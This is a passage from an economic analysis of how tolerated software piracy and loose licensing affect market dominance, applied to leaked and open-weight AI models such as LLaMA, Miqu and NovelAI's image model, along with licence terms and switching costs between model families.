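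Let k be the amount by which one more unit of users raises everyone's willingness to pay. Blackburn scales the units so that, with network size fixed and no copying, raising the price by one unit loses one unit of customers. The monopolist should allow some copying only if k is above 2/3. The best probability that someone who wants a copy will get one is then 3 − 2/k. At k = 0.8, half of those who want a copy should get one, but at k = 0.7, only one in seven should. A fairly small drop in k can therefore justify much stricter protection against copying.

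Blackburn then added a second period, when new users arrive and can still use the complementary software that developers wrote in the first. Copying in the first period therefore raises demand in both. By the second period, complementary software is already plentiful, so another user adds less and the monopolist protects its product at least as strongly as before. Blackburn's example is Windows, which Microsoft first sold on floppy disks that were easy to copy. The later Windows XP stopped working after 30 days on a computer that didn't match Microsoft's records.

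Tightening control over copying works only if the value that early users created carries over to the new version. A new operating system that couldn't run the old programs would lose much of the benefit of past copying. Similarly, a new AI model gains less from its predecessors' popularity if people have to rewrite their tools to use it.

The old version must also become a poor substitute for the new one. This problem doesn't arise in Blackburn's economic model because users live for only one period, so nobody in the second period still has a free copy from the first. Downloaded AI weights, however, keep working indefinitely, so people will pay only for what a new model adds to the old one. Rapid progress helps the developer by making old models obsolete, but people can narrow the gap by fine-tuning them.

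The developer's remaining options are to restrict new versions, charge more for complements or, under a loose licence, start enforcing the existing terms against large companies. None of these steps takes the old weights away from people who already have them.

Finally, users must have no good alternative. Blackburn's monopolist has no competitor, so the people it stops from copying either buy the product or go without. In the Windows and Linux model, some of those people would choose Linux, and each one who did would shrink Microsoft's lead by as much as an equivalent pirate had added to it.

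People may also expect a developer to tighten its terms later. Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat extended their model to users who consider the future value of each system before choosing. They note that users weighed Microsoft's warnings about Linux against the worry that Microsoft would raise prices if Linux failed. If a developer is known for tightening its terms, people may be reluctant to build on its next free model.

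### When the newcomer also charges nothing

Cheap copies deter a newcomer by reducing what it can earn from selling its product, so they have much less effect on a newcomer that doesn't intend to sell. In the numerical example, the newcomer stays out because its revenue would fall about 0.002 short of its entry cost. A small benefit from another source, such as extra chip sales, would change its decision. If the newcomer gave away its identical product, nobody would pay for the incumbent's version or bother to copy it, and the incumbent would earn nothing.

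A newcomer that must charge for access to its model is more vulnerable. In an earlier draft of the Windows and Linux paper, Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat (2003) observed that a firm whose rival charges nothing can make money only to the extent that the two products are imperfect substitutes. Free weights from an established developer would therefore hurt a company whose closed model was about equally good more than one whose model could do things the free model couldn't.

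A newcomer that gives its weights away still has to pay for training. If it plans to recover that cost by selling hosting, the incumbent's free weights can hurt it, because competition among companies that host the incumbent's model limits what the newcomer can charge to host a similar one. Free weights are unlikely to stop a government-funded developer, or one that gives models away to sell more of its own hardware.

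Machado and colleagues' simulations included such a rival, an open-source program that did not need to make a profit. The incumbent earned less when the program was free than when it had a small price, and even less when the program was better.

Giving a product away can even help a newcomer enter a market. Kim (2007), in *Strategic Use of Copyright Protection to Deter Entry*, argued that when there is a complementary market, strong copyright protection can keep newcomers out by making it harder for them to reach a large audience. In some cases, the newcomer does better by giving up copyright protection for its own work. An unknown AI developer might publish its weights for the same reason, and it would have more users to attract if the incumbent guarded its own weights closely.

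An incumbent that already gives its weights away can still benefit from past adoption, but it cannot cut its price to keep its lead, as Microsoft did in the model. If Windows and Linux were both free in that model, all new users would choose whichever was more valuable at the time. They would choose the leader until a rival's advantage in quality outweighed the value of past adoption, and then they would all choose the rival. A newcomer would need a smaller improvement to win them if past adoption added little value or its effect faded quickly.

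## What pirated software did to software markets

In theory, tolerated copying helps a seller when copiers draw in paying users, or when the copiers would otherwise have chosen a rival. Economists have looked for both effects in software markets. Nobody records illegal copies, so most studies infer the amount of piracy from other figures.

### Whether pirates brought in buyers

The best-known estimate comes from Givon, Mahajan and Muller (1995), in *Software Piracy*. They concluded that six out of every seven users of spreadsheets and word processors in Britain had pirate copies, and that these pirates generated more than 80% of new buyers. They had no data on piracy itself and based their estimates on monthly sales of personal computers, spreadsheets and word processors from January 1987 to August 1992.

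Instead, they used a diffusion model, in which a product spreads through advertising and word of mouth. Let N be the number of people with a computer, X the number who have bought the program and Y the number who have copied it. Each month, a fraction a of those without the program buy it because of advertising. Others hear about it from existing users, and a share r of these people buy it while the rest copy it:

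- New buyers = [a + r(b₁X + b₂Y)/N] × (N − X − Y)
- New pirates = (1 − r)[(b₁X + b₂Y)/N] × (N − X − Y)

Here b₁ and b₂ measure how persuasive buyers and pirates are. The estimated amount of piracy is the amount that makes the model best fit the sales curve.

For word processors, the estimates were 0.0002 for a, 0.144 for r and 0.135 for both b₁ and b₂. If 70 out of 1,000 computer owners have bought the program and 420 have copied it, the model predicts that about 29 more will copy it and five will buy it over the next month. Pirates make up six-sevenths of users and are as persuasive as buyers, so in the model their influence accounts for about 84% of the new purchases.

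The two headline results are therefore almost the same result. If six-sevenths of users are pirates, and pirates are estimated to be as persuasive as paying users, then most sales must be attributed to pirates' influence. The model also assumes that nobody who copies a program later buys it, which rules out one of the main ways piracy might help a seller.

*Variable marginal propensities to pirate and the diffusion of computer software* (Waters, 2013) reanalysed the same sales figures and calculated margins of error, which the original paper had not reported. The case for piracy became stronger for spreadsheets, because pirates were the only existing users with a detectable influence on newcomers.

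For word processors, the estimate of how much word of mouth pirates generated depended on an assumption about random variation. In Waters's preferred version, months with unexpectedly high sales tend to have unexpectedly little piracy. Pirates then persuade almost nobody and only displace sales, but the margin of error is wide enough to easily include the original estimate of 0.135. In another version, random variation grows with the market, and pirates account for nearly all the word of mouth. That version fits the data better on one standard measure. Sixty-eight months of sales are evidently too few to settle how much pirates contributed.

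Even if the original estimate is right, it doesn't show that piracy entrenched anyone. The figures cover all spreadsheets and all word processors, so they can't show whether one brand gained at another's expense. Givon, Mahajan and Muller (1997) did consider competing brands. *The Effect of Piracy on the Market Penetration of Subscription Software* (Haruvy, Mahajan and Prasad, 2004) reports their conjecture that Microsoft's Excel may have beaten Lotus 1-2-3, the earlier leader in spreadsheets, because Microsoft was more tolerant of piracy. If so, tolerance helped a challenger displace an established product.

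### Who copied, and whether they would have paid

A seller loses little by tolerating copying if the people who copy could never have afforded the product. Karaganis argues in *Media Piracy in Emerging Economies* that this was usually the case in poorer countries. The study, published by the Social Science Research Council, took some 35 researchers three years and covers music, films and software, mainly in Brazil, India, Russia, South Africa, Mexico and Bolivia. Its introduction, reproduced in part by Stanford CIS (2011), calls piracy a "global pricing problem". Relative to local incomes, a copy of Microsoft Office cost five to ten times as much in Brazil, Russia or South Africa as in the United States or Europe.

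*The Nature and Incidence of Software Piracy* (Athey and Stern, 2015) used much better data on who copied Windows. Computers that receive automatic updates from Microsoft send it the product key that activated their copy of Windows. Athey and Stern used a sample of 10 million machines running Windows 7 in 95 countries in 2011 and 2012. They counted a machine as pirated only if every check on it showed clear signs of misuse, such as a key issued to Dell on a computer that Dell didn't make.

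By this measure, about 25% of the machines had pirated copies. The rate was under 3% in Japan, nearly 60% in Russia, Brazil and China, and nearly 80% in Georgia. These are probably underestimates, because people with pirated copies may be less likely to sign up for updates. The sample also leaves out large organisations with their own licensing agreements.

Athey and Stern found that a country with twice the income per person of another had a piracy rate about 10 percentage points lower. But this difference shrank to about two points, and was no longer statistically significant, when they accounted for the quality of institutions, patents per person, broadband and interest rates. Among cities with similar incomes, they found a piracy rate of 56% in Moscow and 15% in Sydney. They concluded that weak institutions explain piracy better than low incomes do, which suggests that some pirates could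 have paid.

This conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. When Athey and Stern controlled only for the rule of law, a doubling of income still went with a statistically significant fall of about four points. Income stopped mattering only after they added patents, broadband prices and interest rates, which tend to differ between rich and poor countries. Comparisons between countries also can't show which people within a country copied. Both were consulting researchers at Microsoft when they did the work, and they disclosed in the 2013 working paper that Athey had a long-term consulting relationship with the company.

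Their data do show that when every version was free, most pirates chose the most advanced one, Windows Ultimate. It made up more than 70% of pirated copies, and nearly 70% of all copies of Ultimate were pirated. Home Basic, a cheap version Microsoft had designed for emerging markets, may have won back few pirates, since they could get Ultimate for free.

*Steal This Software* (Cone, 2006) reports that Bin Gu and Vijay Mahajan analysed six years of sales and piracy data from 50 countries and found that strict enforcement lowered sellers' profitability in countries with a large gap between rich and poor. They advised vendors to pursue large companies instead of small users. This fits the idea that tolerated copying is a form of price discrimination. Countries with strict enforcement differ in many other ways, though, so the comparison can't establish that enforcement caused the lower profits.

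### Whether firms chose to allow copying

Many software firms of the 1980s used copy protection and then gave it up. Shy and Thisse cite two announcements. In February 1985, PC Week reported that MicroPro would drop protection from its word processor WordStar 2000, to avoid hardware incompatibilities and simplify installation. In August 1986, Computerworld reported that Ashton-Tate would do the same for its database program dBase.

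Both firms clearly chose to drop protection, but MicroPro said it did so because protection inconvenienced paying customers. Shy and Thisse suggest that competition for users was a second motive, which their model can explain but these announcements don't confirm. Dropping protection also didn't secure either product line's future, since WordStar and dBase both later lost their markets to rivals.

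The legal scholar Ariel Katz argued in *A Network Effects Perspective on Software Piracy* that weak copy protection must be at least partly a business decision. People who expect thieves lock up their belongings, yet software publishers complained of theft while leaving their products easy to copy. The usual explanation was that protection was impractical, but Katz thought that did not fully explain this.

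Katz also explained why a publisher might prefer piracy to an official discount for poorer users. Traders could buy discounted copies and resell them in more expensive markets, and regulators might object to the price difference. A discount could also encourage paying customers to wait for a lower price, whereas piracy leaves the official price unchanged.

These motives are plausible, but that doesn't show that publishers acted on them. Protection that annoys customers may not be worth having, even when it is technically possible. Katz relied on the British estimates for evidence that pirates generated sales, so the argument doesn't independently confirm those estimates.

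Microsoft's response to a leak in 2009 is better evidence of deliberate leniency. Weeks after Microsoft sent Windows 7 to computer makers, a product key issued to Lenovo appeared online. Microsoft gave Lenovo a new key but let people keep activating Windows with the leaked one. Their screens turned black and a warning appeared every half hour, but they still received updates. Websites soon explained how to remove both the black screen and the warning. Microsoft said its aim was to protect users from malware and identity theft, and unpatched computers can also spread viruses to paying customers. So its leniency may have had nothing to do with enlarging the user base.

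Stricter enforcement might not have reduced piracy much. Athey and Stern looked at new Windows installations in Britain, India and Finland around the time each country blocked the Pirate Bay, then the largest source of pirated files. Piracy did not fall noticeably in any of the three compared with similar countries. A firm that can do little to stop copying may therefore seem more tolerant of it than it is.

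The most quoted evidence of a deliberate strategy is Bill Gates's 1998 remark at the University of Washington that people in China bought about three million computers a year but didn't pay for software. ITPro's *A question of piracy* quotes him as saying that if they "are going to steal it, we want them to steal ours". He said they would get "sort of addicted", and Microsoft would work out how to collect sometime in the next decade. The original report appears to be a CNET News story of 2 July 1998, *Gates, Buffett a bit bearish*, which a participant in a 2016 GOG.com forum thread cited from Wikiquote.

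The remark shows what Gates hoped for, but it was a poor forecast of whether users would pay. About 14 years later, nearly 60% of the Chinese machines in Athey and Stern's sample still ran pirated copies of Windows. We can't tell from the sample whether piracy had kept those users away from Linux, because it contains only Windows machines.

### Whether pirated Windows held back Linux

The economist Arne Rogde Gramstad tested this more directly in *Software Piracy and Linux Adoption*. According to TorrentFreak's *Software Piracy Hurts Linux Adoption, Research Finds*, Gramstad compared countries' piracy rates with Linux's share of desktop users, controlling for income and anti-piracy efforts. Neowin's *Piracy could be helping Windows marketshare* reports that the data covered 104 countries. A 1% higher piracy rate was associated with a Linux share about 0.5% lower. These are relative changes,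 so if Linux had 1% of users, a 1% higher piracy rate would correspond to a share of about 0.995%.

If this relationship held in a world without piracy, the Linux share would rise from about 1% to 1.5%. That would be a large gain for Linux but would hardly affect Windows, so even on this estimate, piracy explains very little of Microsoft's lead.

The piracy rates came from the Business Software Alliance, an industry group. It estimated how much software a typical computer in each country had and subtracted what people had paid for, so an error in either figure would make the piracy rate wrong. A third factor might also explain the pattern. For example, countries with many skilled programmers might have both more Linux users and less piracy.

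The comparison could also understate the effect. Linux is much the same everywhere, so if piracy in China discouraged people from improving it or writing applications for it, users in Japan would lose out too, and comparing the two countries would not reveal that loss. Yet Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat's model depends on this feedback into Linux's development.

The evidence is weaker still for free office software. IT World Canada reported that Louis Suarez-Potts, community manager of the OpenOffice.org project, believed people with free copies of Microsoft Office saw no reason to contribute to an open-source alternative. He was well placed to notice this, but he had a stake in the matter and offered no measurements to support his opinion.

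The causal evidence is thin. A stronger study would follow users before and after a sudden change in piracy, in places that had the change and places that didn't. *The Implications of Incumbent Intellectual Property Strategies for Open Source Software Success* (Wen, 2012) used this approach to study a different threat to Linux, the software company SCO's lawsuit against IBM. After SCO sued, downloads of business projects built specifically for the disputed platform fell by 34% more than those of comparable projects, and developer activity fell by 86% more. Legal risk seems to have held back open-source software, so a study that ignored it might wrongly attribute some of the damage to piracy.

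### Other reasons why Windows lasted

Windows was also the leading system on personal computers in American workplaces, even though Athey and Stern found that the United States had one of the lowest piracy rates in the world. Piracy can't have been necessary for its success there.

Preinstallation is a more obvious explanation. Most people who acquired Windows legally got it with a new computer, through Microsoft's agreements with manufacturers. They had Windows before they chose an operating system, and would have had to install Linux themselves. Pirated Windows competed with Linux mainly on computers that came without a system or needed an upgrade. Within a given country, piracy rates were about 39 percentage points lower on machines from the 20 leading manufacturers than on others.

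File formats and the supply of applications also favoured Windows. Someone with years of Word and Excel files needed a replacement that could open them properly, and many programs and games ran only on Windows. In a 1998 memo attributed to him, which the GOG.com thread also quotes, Gates objected to making Office documents display well in other companies' browsers and wanted them to depend on features of Microsoft's own. This would have made switching harder for everyone with such documents, whether or not they had paid for Office.

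Hong and Rezende (2006), in *Network Effects, Switching Costs, and Underlying Preferences in Operating Systems for Servers*, used surveys of more than 100,000 American workplaces a year from 2000 to 2004. Workplaces tended to keep the server operating system they already had, which could mean either that switching was expensive or that they preferred that system. Hong and Rezende separated the two explanations statistically and found that switching costs mattered, but much less than they appeared to when the analysis ignored lasting preferences.

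They found no significant network effect, but they tested only whether using a system on personal computers made a workplace more likely to choose it for servers. Their results don't rule out an effect through the supply of desktop applications, and they don't cover home users in countries with a lot of piracy. The results do show how easily researchers can mistake a preference for lock-in.

### Which other products might follow the same pattern

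Where software leaders lasted, users typically had files that rivals couldn't read well and skills they would have to relearn if they switched. One participant in the GOG.com thread described giving 50 colleagues a version of Linux to try for a week. All of them rejected it, complaining first about the unfamiliar interface and then about trouble with their Word and Excel files. This is only an anonymous anecdote, but people using pirated copies of Windows would face the same two problems.

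Lotus 1-2-3 had many users, paying and non-paying, but they did not save it once Excel could open its files. Shy and Thisse cite research by Neil Gandal, who found that spreadsheet users highly valued compatibility with Lotus files. Because Excel offered that compatibility, people could switch to it and keep their old work.

Recorded music creates neither of these switching costs, since a listener can play a different band's CD without converting or relearning anything. *Piracy and the Legitimate Demand for Recorded Music* (Hui and Png, 2003) studied CD sales in several countries from 1994 to 1998 and found that piracy reduced legal demand, though by considerably less than the industry claimed. Any benefit from wider exposure was too small to offset the lost sales.

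In Haruvy and colleagues' model of subscription software, tolerating piracy is less worthwhile if the product has a short life, spreads quickly anyway or has users who switch easily. AI models go out of date much faster than Windows did, so a developer would have less time to profit from people who use any one model without paying.

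## Leaked weights and licences that are not enforced

A leaked weights file is the closest thing in AI to a pirated program. Weights from NovelAI, Meta and Mistral leaked between October 2022 and January 2024. All three companies could have asked websites to delete the copies, but only NovelAI and Meta did.

### NovelAI's image model, October 2022

NovelAI is a subscription service for generating stories and pictures, run by the American company Anlatan. In October 2022 it launched an anime-style image model, and within days the weights were circulating online. According to Aituts, a tutorial site, the model was a modified version of Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model that Stability AI had released that August.

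Anlatan had a fairly strong legal position because program code leaked along with the weights, and copyright clearly protects code. In a notice to GitHub, the main site for sharing code, Anlatan (2022) demanded that it remove one repository (a project's folder of files) and 23 copies. The repository linked to the leaked model and contained some of Anlatan's server software. Anlatan called this software piracy and complained that it had caught the same user before.

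Such notices work against exact copies, but people were already changing the model. Someone fine-tuned it into Anything V3, which became very popular, and others merged Anything V3 with more anime models. The leaked weights soon became hard to trace. In a Hugging Face discussion, *Was the leaked NAI model, or a merge containing it, the base*, a user asked a model's maker whether the model contained the leaked weights. The maker replied that it might, because they had forgotten which models they had merged.

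LibreSD was still offering the leaked files on its Hugging Face page, *NovelAI*, in April 2025, two and a half years after the leak. The page labelled them with Stable Diffusion's licence, which allows commercial use, although Anlatan had never offered the files on those terms. Anlatan had itself published the model on 20 August 2024, as NovelAI's *nai-anime-v1-full*. NovelAI described it as "our oldest anime model" and allowed only research and personal use.

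Anlatan did not tolerate copying of the model in 2022, when the model was its current product. Once the company had newer models to sell, it gave this one away, which legalised the personal use it had failed to stop.

### Meta's first LLaMA, March 2023

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, in four sizes from 7 billion to 65 billion weights. Researchers could apply for the files if they agreed to a non-commercial licence, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. A week later, someone posted a torrent link to the whole package on the message board 4chan. Torrents let people download a file from one another, so Meta had no central site to shut down. CyberScoop reported that one person proposed adding the link to Meta's own GitHub page.

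Meta could still pursue the websites that hosted copies or helped people find them. On 20 March, a contractor acting for the company sent GitHub a notice about llama-dl, a repository for downloading the weights. In it, Meta (2023) claimed copyright in LLaMA and stated that most copies of the repository were infringing too. GitHub applied the notice to all 403 repositories in the network, but the torrent was unaffected.

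In June, two US senators asked Meta for an explanation in a letter reproduced in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2023). They put the word "leak" in quotation marks. They wrote that Meta should have known LLaMA would spread widely, and that Meta's chief AI scientist had called open models key to the company's commercial success. They asked how many researchers had received the weights, what had prevented them from sharing the files, and whether Meta had sent any takedown notices.

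The senators stopped short of accusing Meta of wanting the leak, and the evidence for that would be weak. Giving the complete files to many outsiders was careless if Meta wanted to keep them private, but a company that wanted its model to spread could have published it, as Meta did with the next one. A deliberate leak might have let Meta avoid blame for misuse, but the senators blamed it anyway.

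Meta resisted the copying for the first few weeks. After it stopped sending notices, the copying is better described as tolerated, although by then Meta had few effective options. It released Llama 2 for anyone to download in July 2023, and had added several versions of Llama 3 by March 2025. By then, few people probably had much reason to use the leaked original weights, although people were still using software first written for them.

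### Mistral's "Miqu", January 2024

Around 28 January 2024, a user called Miqu Dev posted a language model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face. It did so well on some tests that people suspected it came from Mistral, a French developer known for its open-weight models. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked it, VentureBeat reported. Mistral had made the model by retraining Meta's Llama 2. The leaked version was quantised and carried a watermark, a hidden pattern that can help a developer identify its model.

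Mistral was better placed than Meta to act against its leak, because the files were on a well-known site that accepts takedown requests and Mensch evidently knew which customer they had come from. Mensch proposed an edit to the *miqu-1-70b* page, under the heading "Might consider attribution", instead of demanding the files' removal. The uploader, miqudev, accepted the edit, and the files were still there a year later.

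Other users soon built on the model. One converted the compressed files back into the 16-bit format that most tools for modifying models expect. Another merged it with other models to make Midnight Miqu, a model for role-play and fiction. *miqu 1 103b GGUF* is a larger model with 120 layers, made by stacking three overlapping blocks of Miqu's 80. It was still on Hugging Face in August 2026 but had only 28 downloads a month. Midnight Miqu lasted better. Puter was offering it to app developers that month, and Featherless' *Midnight-Miqu-70B-v1.5* (2026) lists a copy uploaded in April 2026.

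This is the clearest of the three cases of tolerated diffusion, but Mistral lost little by tolerating the copying. Miqu was an old model, and Mensch used the attention to promise better ones. A copyright complaint might also have been awkward, since Mistral had built Miqu on Meta's weights. The company was stricter with some later models. Its research licence, for example, does not allow commercial use and requires anyone who shares a modified version to state prominently that they changed it.

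Mistral's leniency also left users without any firm rights. According to the description of Midnight Miqu in *sophosympatheia Midnight Miqu 70B v1.5 GGUF*, Mistral "has been cool about it so far", but the model is suitable only for personal use and anyone who downloads it takes on the legal risk. A company could hardly build a product on those terms, though a hobbyist could accept them.

### Two incidents in 2026

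Two incidents at Anthropic in 2026 that the press called leaks did not involve copied weights. In April, a group gained unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had restricted to about 40 companies. Fortune (2026) reported that the group had been using the model ever since and that Anthropic was investigating access through an outside vendor. People who only have access to a model depend on the developer's servers, so Anthropic could cut the group off once it found out how they were getting in. Meta could not do this to people who had downloaded LLaMA.

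The other leak was of the source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. According to The Star's *Anthropic rushes to limit leak of Claude Code source code* (2026), Anthropic blamed a packaging mistake, not a security breach. The tool's annualised revenue was more than $2.5 billion. The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8,000 times* reported that Anthropic had GitHub remove more than 8,000 copies and adaptations. One programmer kept the code available by using AI to rewrite it in other programming languages.

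Anthropic's response was much tougher than Mistral's. Anthropic had a valuable current product to protect and a clearer legal right, since people had written the code or directed its writing. Either could explain the difference. NovelAI's behaviour suggests that commercial value matters a good deal, because the company fought copies of its model when it was new but gave the model away once it had aged.

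### What the leaks caused

The best-known argument that a leak helped a developer comes from an internal memo written in April 2023 by Luke Sernau, an engineer at Meta's rival Google. Sernau argued that Google was losing its lead to open models such as LLaMA, as Fortune (2023) reported. SemiAnalysis, a consulting firm, published the memo in May. Sernau noted that the leaked model had no training in following instructions or holding a conversation, so outsiders had to add these abilities. He concluded that Meta was the big winner because it could use all this free work in its own products, according to The Decoder's summary of the memo.

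Sernau wrote the memo about a month after the leak to persuade Google to change its strategy. It is good evidence of how much activity one well-informed competitor saw, but not of how much of that activity the leak caused. Meta had already approved many researchers to use LLaMA, and a university group like the one that made Alpaca was the kind of applicant it had in mind, so some of the early derivatives would probably have appeared without a leak.

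The leak also had only about four and a half months to produce a separate effect before Meta released Llama 2, which businesses could use too. From then on, people could build on Meta's models with its permission, so any later growth in the Llama family could be due to the open release.

The leak may have encouraged Meta to release Llama 2 openly by showing how many people wanted to build on its models. But it didn't force the release, because nobody had leaked Llama 2. Meta had been sharing weights with researchers before the leak, and its chief AI scientist had a commercial argument for openness. The leak probably brought Meta more hobbyists and independent programmers a few months early, but it is impossible to tell from a single case whether they would have come anyway.

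The other two leaks are a useful comparison because neither developer followed up by openly releasing a better model of the same line. Neither leak seems to have created a lasting family of models under its developer's control. Anything V3 and its descendants worked with tools for Stable Diffusion, and Miqu worked with tools for Llama, so the leaks enlarged the installed bases of Stability AI and Meta, whose models NovelAI and Mistral had modified. Mistral did get some advertising, since visitors to the page for the 120-layer version of Miqu are urged to use Mistral's newer official models. There are no figures on how many of those visitors became customers.

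### What the Llama and RAIL licences require

Llama 2 was free to download, but Meta attached conditions. Later Llama versions kept most of these conditions but changed the rules on naming and on training other models. Stable Diffusion uses a Responsible AI Licence (RAIL), which resembles an open-source licence but also forbids certain harmful uses.

| Subject | Llama 2 licence (July 2023) | Llama 3.1 licence (July 2024) | Stable Diffusion's RAIL licence (August 2022) |
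|---|---|---|---|
| Very large companies | Need Meta's permission above 700 million monthly users | Same | No special rule |
| Naming | Keep Meta's copyright notice | Also display "Built with Llama" and start a derivative's name with "Llama" | Keep notices and mark changed files |
| Training other models | Forbidden, unless they are Llama derivatives | Allowed, but the name of any model shared with others must start with "Llama" | Allowed, but a model trained to imitate the original counts as a derivative |
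| Forbidden uses | Separate acceptable use policy | Same approach | List attached to the licence |
| Passing the model on | Include Meta's licence | Same | Bind the next user to the same list |

The rule for companies with more than 700 million monthly users affected only a handful of firms, mainly Meta's biggest competitors. It covered only companies that had passed that threshold in the month before the model's release, so a start-up that passed it later could keep using the model on the same terms. Meta kept the right to bargain with the few companies most able to pay or compete.

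Meta's change to its rule on training other models also made commercial sense. The Llama 2 licence prohibited using the model's answers to train a competing model, but Meta would have struggled to detect breaches. From Llama 3.1 on, Meta allowed this if developers used the Llama name. Developers who complied would advertise Llama, and outsiders could more easily see how many models depended on it.

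Meta's acceptable use policy prohibits activities including weapons development, malware and practising medicine without a licence. Stable Diffusion's licence prohibits uses including exploiting children, spreading false information to harm others, giving medical advice and making fully automated decisions that damage someone's legal rights. Anyone who shares the model must include these restrictions in an enforceable agreement with the next user. The restrictions are meant to follow the weights from user to user, even though the original developer never deals with most of them.

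### How terms disappear along the way

Jewitt and colleagues tested whether licence restrictions follow models into applications. They took 9,112 popular models from Hugging Face and searched GitHub for Python programs that mentioned them. They kept the repositories whose code loaded a model, which left 136,375 repositories using 6,999 models. They compared each model's licence with the licences in the repository.

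Of the 362,424 links between models and applications in the study, 128,568 (35.5%) had licence conflicts. In 85% of the conflicts, the model had a licence written for AI, such as Llama's or a RAIL licence, and the application had a permissive one. Only 0.4% of applications that used models with AI-specific licences kept those terms. Applications kept non-commercial terms in 6.7% of cases. Among restrictive licences, they most often kept the terms of copyleft ones, which require people to share modified versions on the same terms, at 25.3%.

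The overall rate depends heavily on what counts as a conflict. When Jewitt and colleagues applied two older sets of compatibility rules to the same links, they found conflicts in only 1.1% and 3.2% of them. Those rules were designed for ordinary software and don't cover most of the special conditions in AI licences. The 35.5% rate therefore depends mostly on the judgement that an application breaches an AI-specific licence if it doesn't reproduce the model's terms.

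That judgement is often debatable. Many of these programs contain no weights, only an instruction to download them from Hugging Face. A programmer who puts an MIT licence on such a program is licensing the code, and the user who runs it still gets the weights under the original terms. Jewitt and colleagues also found that 81.5% of repositories that used closed models through a paid service had permissive licences. Their developers probably just chose the usual licence for open-source code, and clearly weren't trying to relicense OpenAI's models.

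A safer conclusion is that the licence terms usually get lost before they reach users. Someone who installs an application may never learn that the model inside it has a list of forbidden uses, whether or not the programmer has broken the licence. Jewitt and colleagues also found conflicts in 17.5% of 79,667 links between training datasets and models, so terms start to go missing before anyone builds an application.

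Defiance is unlikely to be the main reason people ignore licences, because they also neglect terms that are easy to follow. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* found that 95.8% of 4,077 models with permissive labels lacked the required licence text. Even when a model had a complete notice, only 5.75% of the applications using it kept that notice. Complying would have meant copying a short text file, without giving up any rights. For their own code, 74.2% of the same applications provided both a licence and a copyright notice, so the programmers knew how licences worked but don't seem to have thought that a model needed one.

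### Why companies may obey a licence that others ignore

Developers rarely seem to enforce their licences. In their notices, Anlatan and Meta objected to the distribution of leaked files, not to how anyone had used a model. Meta's reported complaint to the Heretic project comes closest to enforcement against people who had changed a published model. No lawsuit over the use restrictions in an open-weight licence was publicly known by the end of 2024.

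A company may still take these licences seriously, because a lawsuit can ruin it even if the other side's case is weak. Jewitt and colleagues give the example of Ross Intelligence, a legal research start-up that the publisher Thomson Reuters sued for copying its material. Ross shut down because of its legal costs, long before a final judgment. That dispute was over training data, but a small firm accused of breaching a model licence would face a similar problem.

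Companies are also easier to sue than hobbyists because they have known addresses and money to pay damages. If they downloaded Llama from Meta, they accepted its terms directly, so Meta could sue them without relying on copyright.

Meta's licences for Llama 4 and for the image-reading versions of Llama 3.2 do not grant rights to people or companies based in the European Union. A student in Berlin could download a copy from someone else at little risk, but a bank in Frankfurt would need to explain to its auditors why it was using a model without a licence.

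A loose licence can therefore separate customers in roughly the way the piracy models require. Individuals use the model for free, and larger companies must negotiate or stay away. The drift studies can't show how often companies stay away, because they cover public code on GitHub, where hobby projects and research are common. A company that rejected Llama on legal advice, or broke the terms in its private code, would not appear in that data.

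The developer gains from this arrangement only if the companies deterred by the licence pay for something. Many can switch to a good model with fewer conditions, and the developer then loses potential users to a rival.

### The move towards Apache and MIT

This may be one reason why permissive licences are so common. By April 2025, 62.8% of the 605,367 models whose licence labels Jewitt and colleagues examined had permissive licences, and 19.0% had AI-specific ones. Lawyers already know the Apache and MIT licences from ordinary software, so a company can adopt a model without a long review. Apache 2.0 also licenses any patents that contributors hold on their work. Once one developer offers a strong model on these terms, a rival that attaches special conditions is at a disadvantage.

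A developer loses little by dropping licence conditions if it couldn't enforce them anyway or makes its money elsewhere. RedMonk notes that Nvidia releases models to help sell chips, and that IBM can sell consulting and software to companies that use its models. Both want as many businesses as possible to adopt their models, and restrictions would hinder that. Nineteen Nvidia models use OpenMDW, a licence the Linux Foundation designed for AI because ordinary software licences cover models poorly. In August 2026 the foundation asked the Open Source Initiative to approve the licence, and the discussion soon exceeded 90 messages.

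Some developers are instead placing more restrictions on their largest models. Moonshot put tighter terms on Kimi K3 than on K2, and Alibaba's restrictive licence for Qwen 3.8-Max covers only the large version. Meta kept Muse Spark closed and promised a smaller model, Muse Glimmer, under Apache 2.0.

Model size could explain much of this pattern. Thousands of people can run a small model on their own computers, where the developer is very unlikely to find out what they do with it. The largest models reach most users through hosting companies, which are easy to find and charge. Developers also gain more from restricting these models, which compete most directly with their own paid services.

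## What makes it costly to leave a model family

Permissive terms can bring a developer more users, but the developer gains little if those users leave as soon as a better model appears. How hard it is to leave depends on what users have built around the weights. Some of that work fits only one model, while shared software and file formats have made the rest easy to move to another model.

Models go out of date so quickly that few users can keep one indefinitely, so moving to a rival's model should be compared with upgrading to the same developer's next one. Work that a firm would have to redo either way doesn't tie it to the model family.

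| Layer | What a move requires | Who controls it | Has a common standard removed the cost? | Also needed for an upgrade? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and inference software | Software that supports the new design | Open-source maintainers | Yes, for common designs | Sometimes |
| Tokenizer and chat template | New length limits and message formats | The model's developer | Partly | Sometimes |
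| Adapters | Retraining | Whoever trained them | No | Yes |
| Compressed files | Downloading or making new ones | Open-source maintainers and volunteers | Almost entirely | Yes |
| Prompts and tuning settings | Revision by trial and error | The user | No | Yes, but usually less |
| Training data and tests | Rerunning the tests | The user | None needed | Yes |
| Hardware optimisation | New speed and memory checks | Chip makers and software engineers | Partly | Usually |
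| Staff knowledge | Learning a new model's weaknesses | The user | No | Yes, but usually less |

### How LLaMA's design spread

A model's *architecture* is the plan of its calculations, which specifies the number and size of its layers and the arithmetic that connects them. Software can't run a weights file unless it supports that model's architecture. If people's inference software doesn't support the architecture of a rival's model, they have to wait until someone adds it.

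This was rarely a problem in 2023 and 2024, because many developers copied the design of Meta's LLaMA. Meta had assembled it from published ideas, such as marking a word's position by rotating the numbers that represent the word. Alibaba's first Qwen models kept most of the design, as did the first language models from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer.

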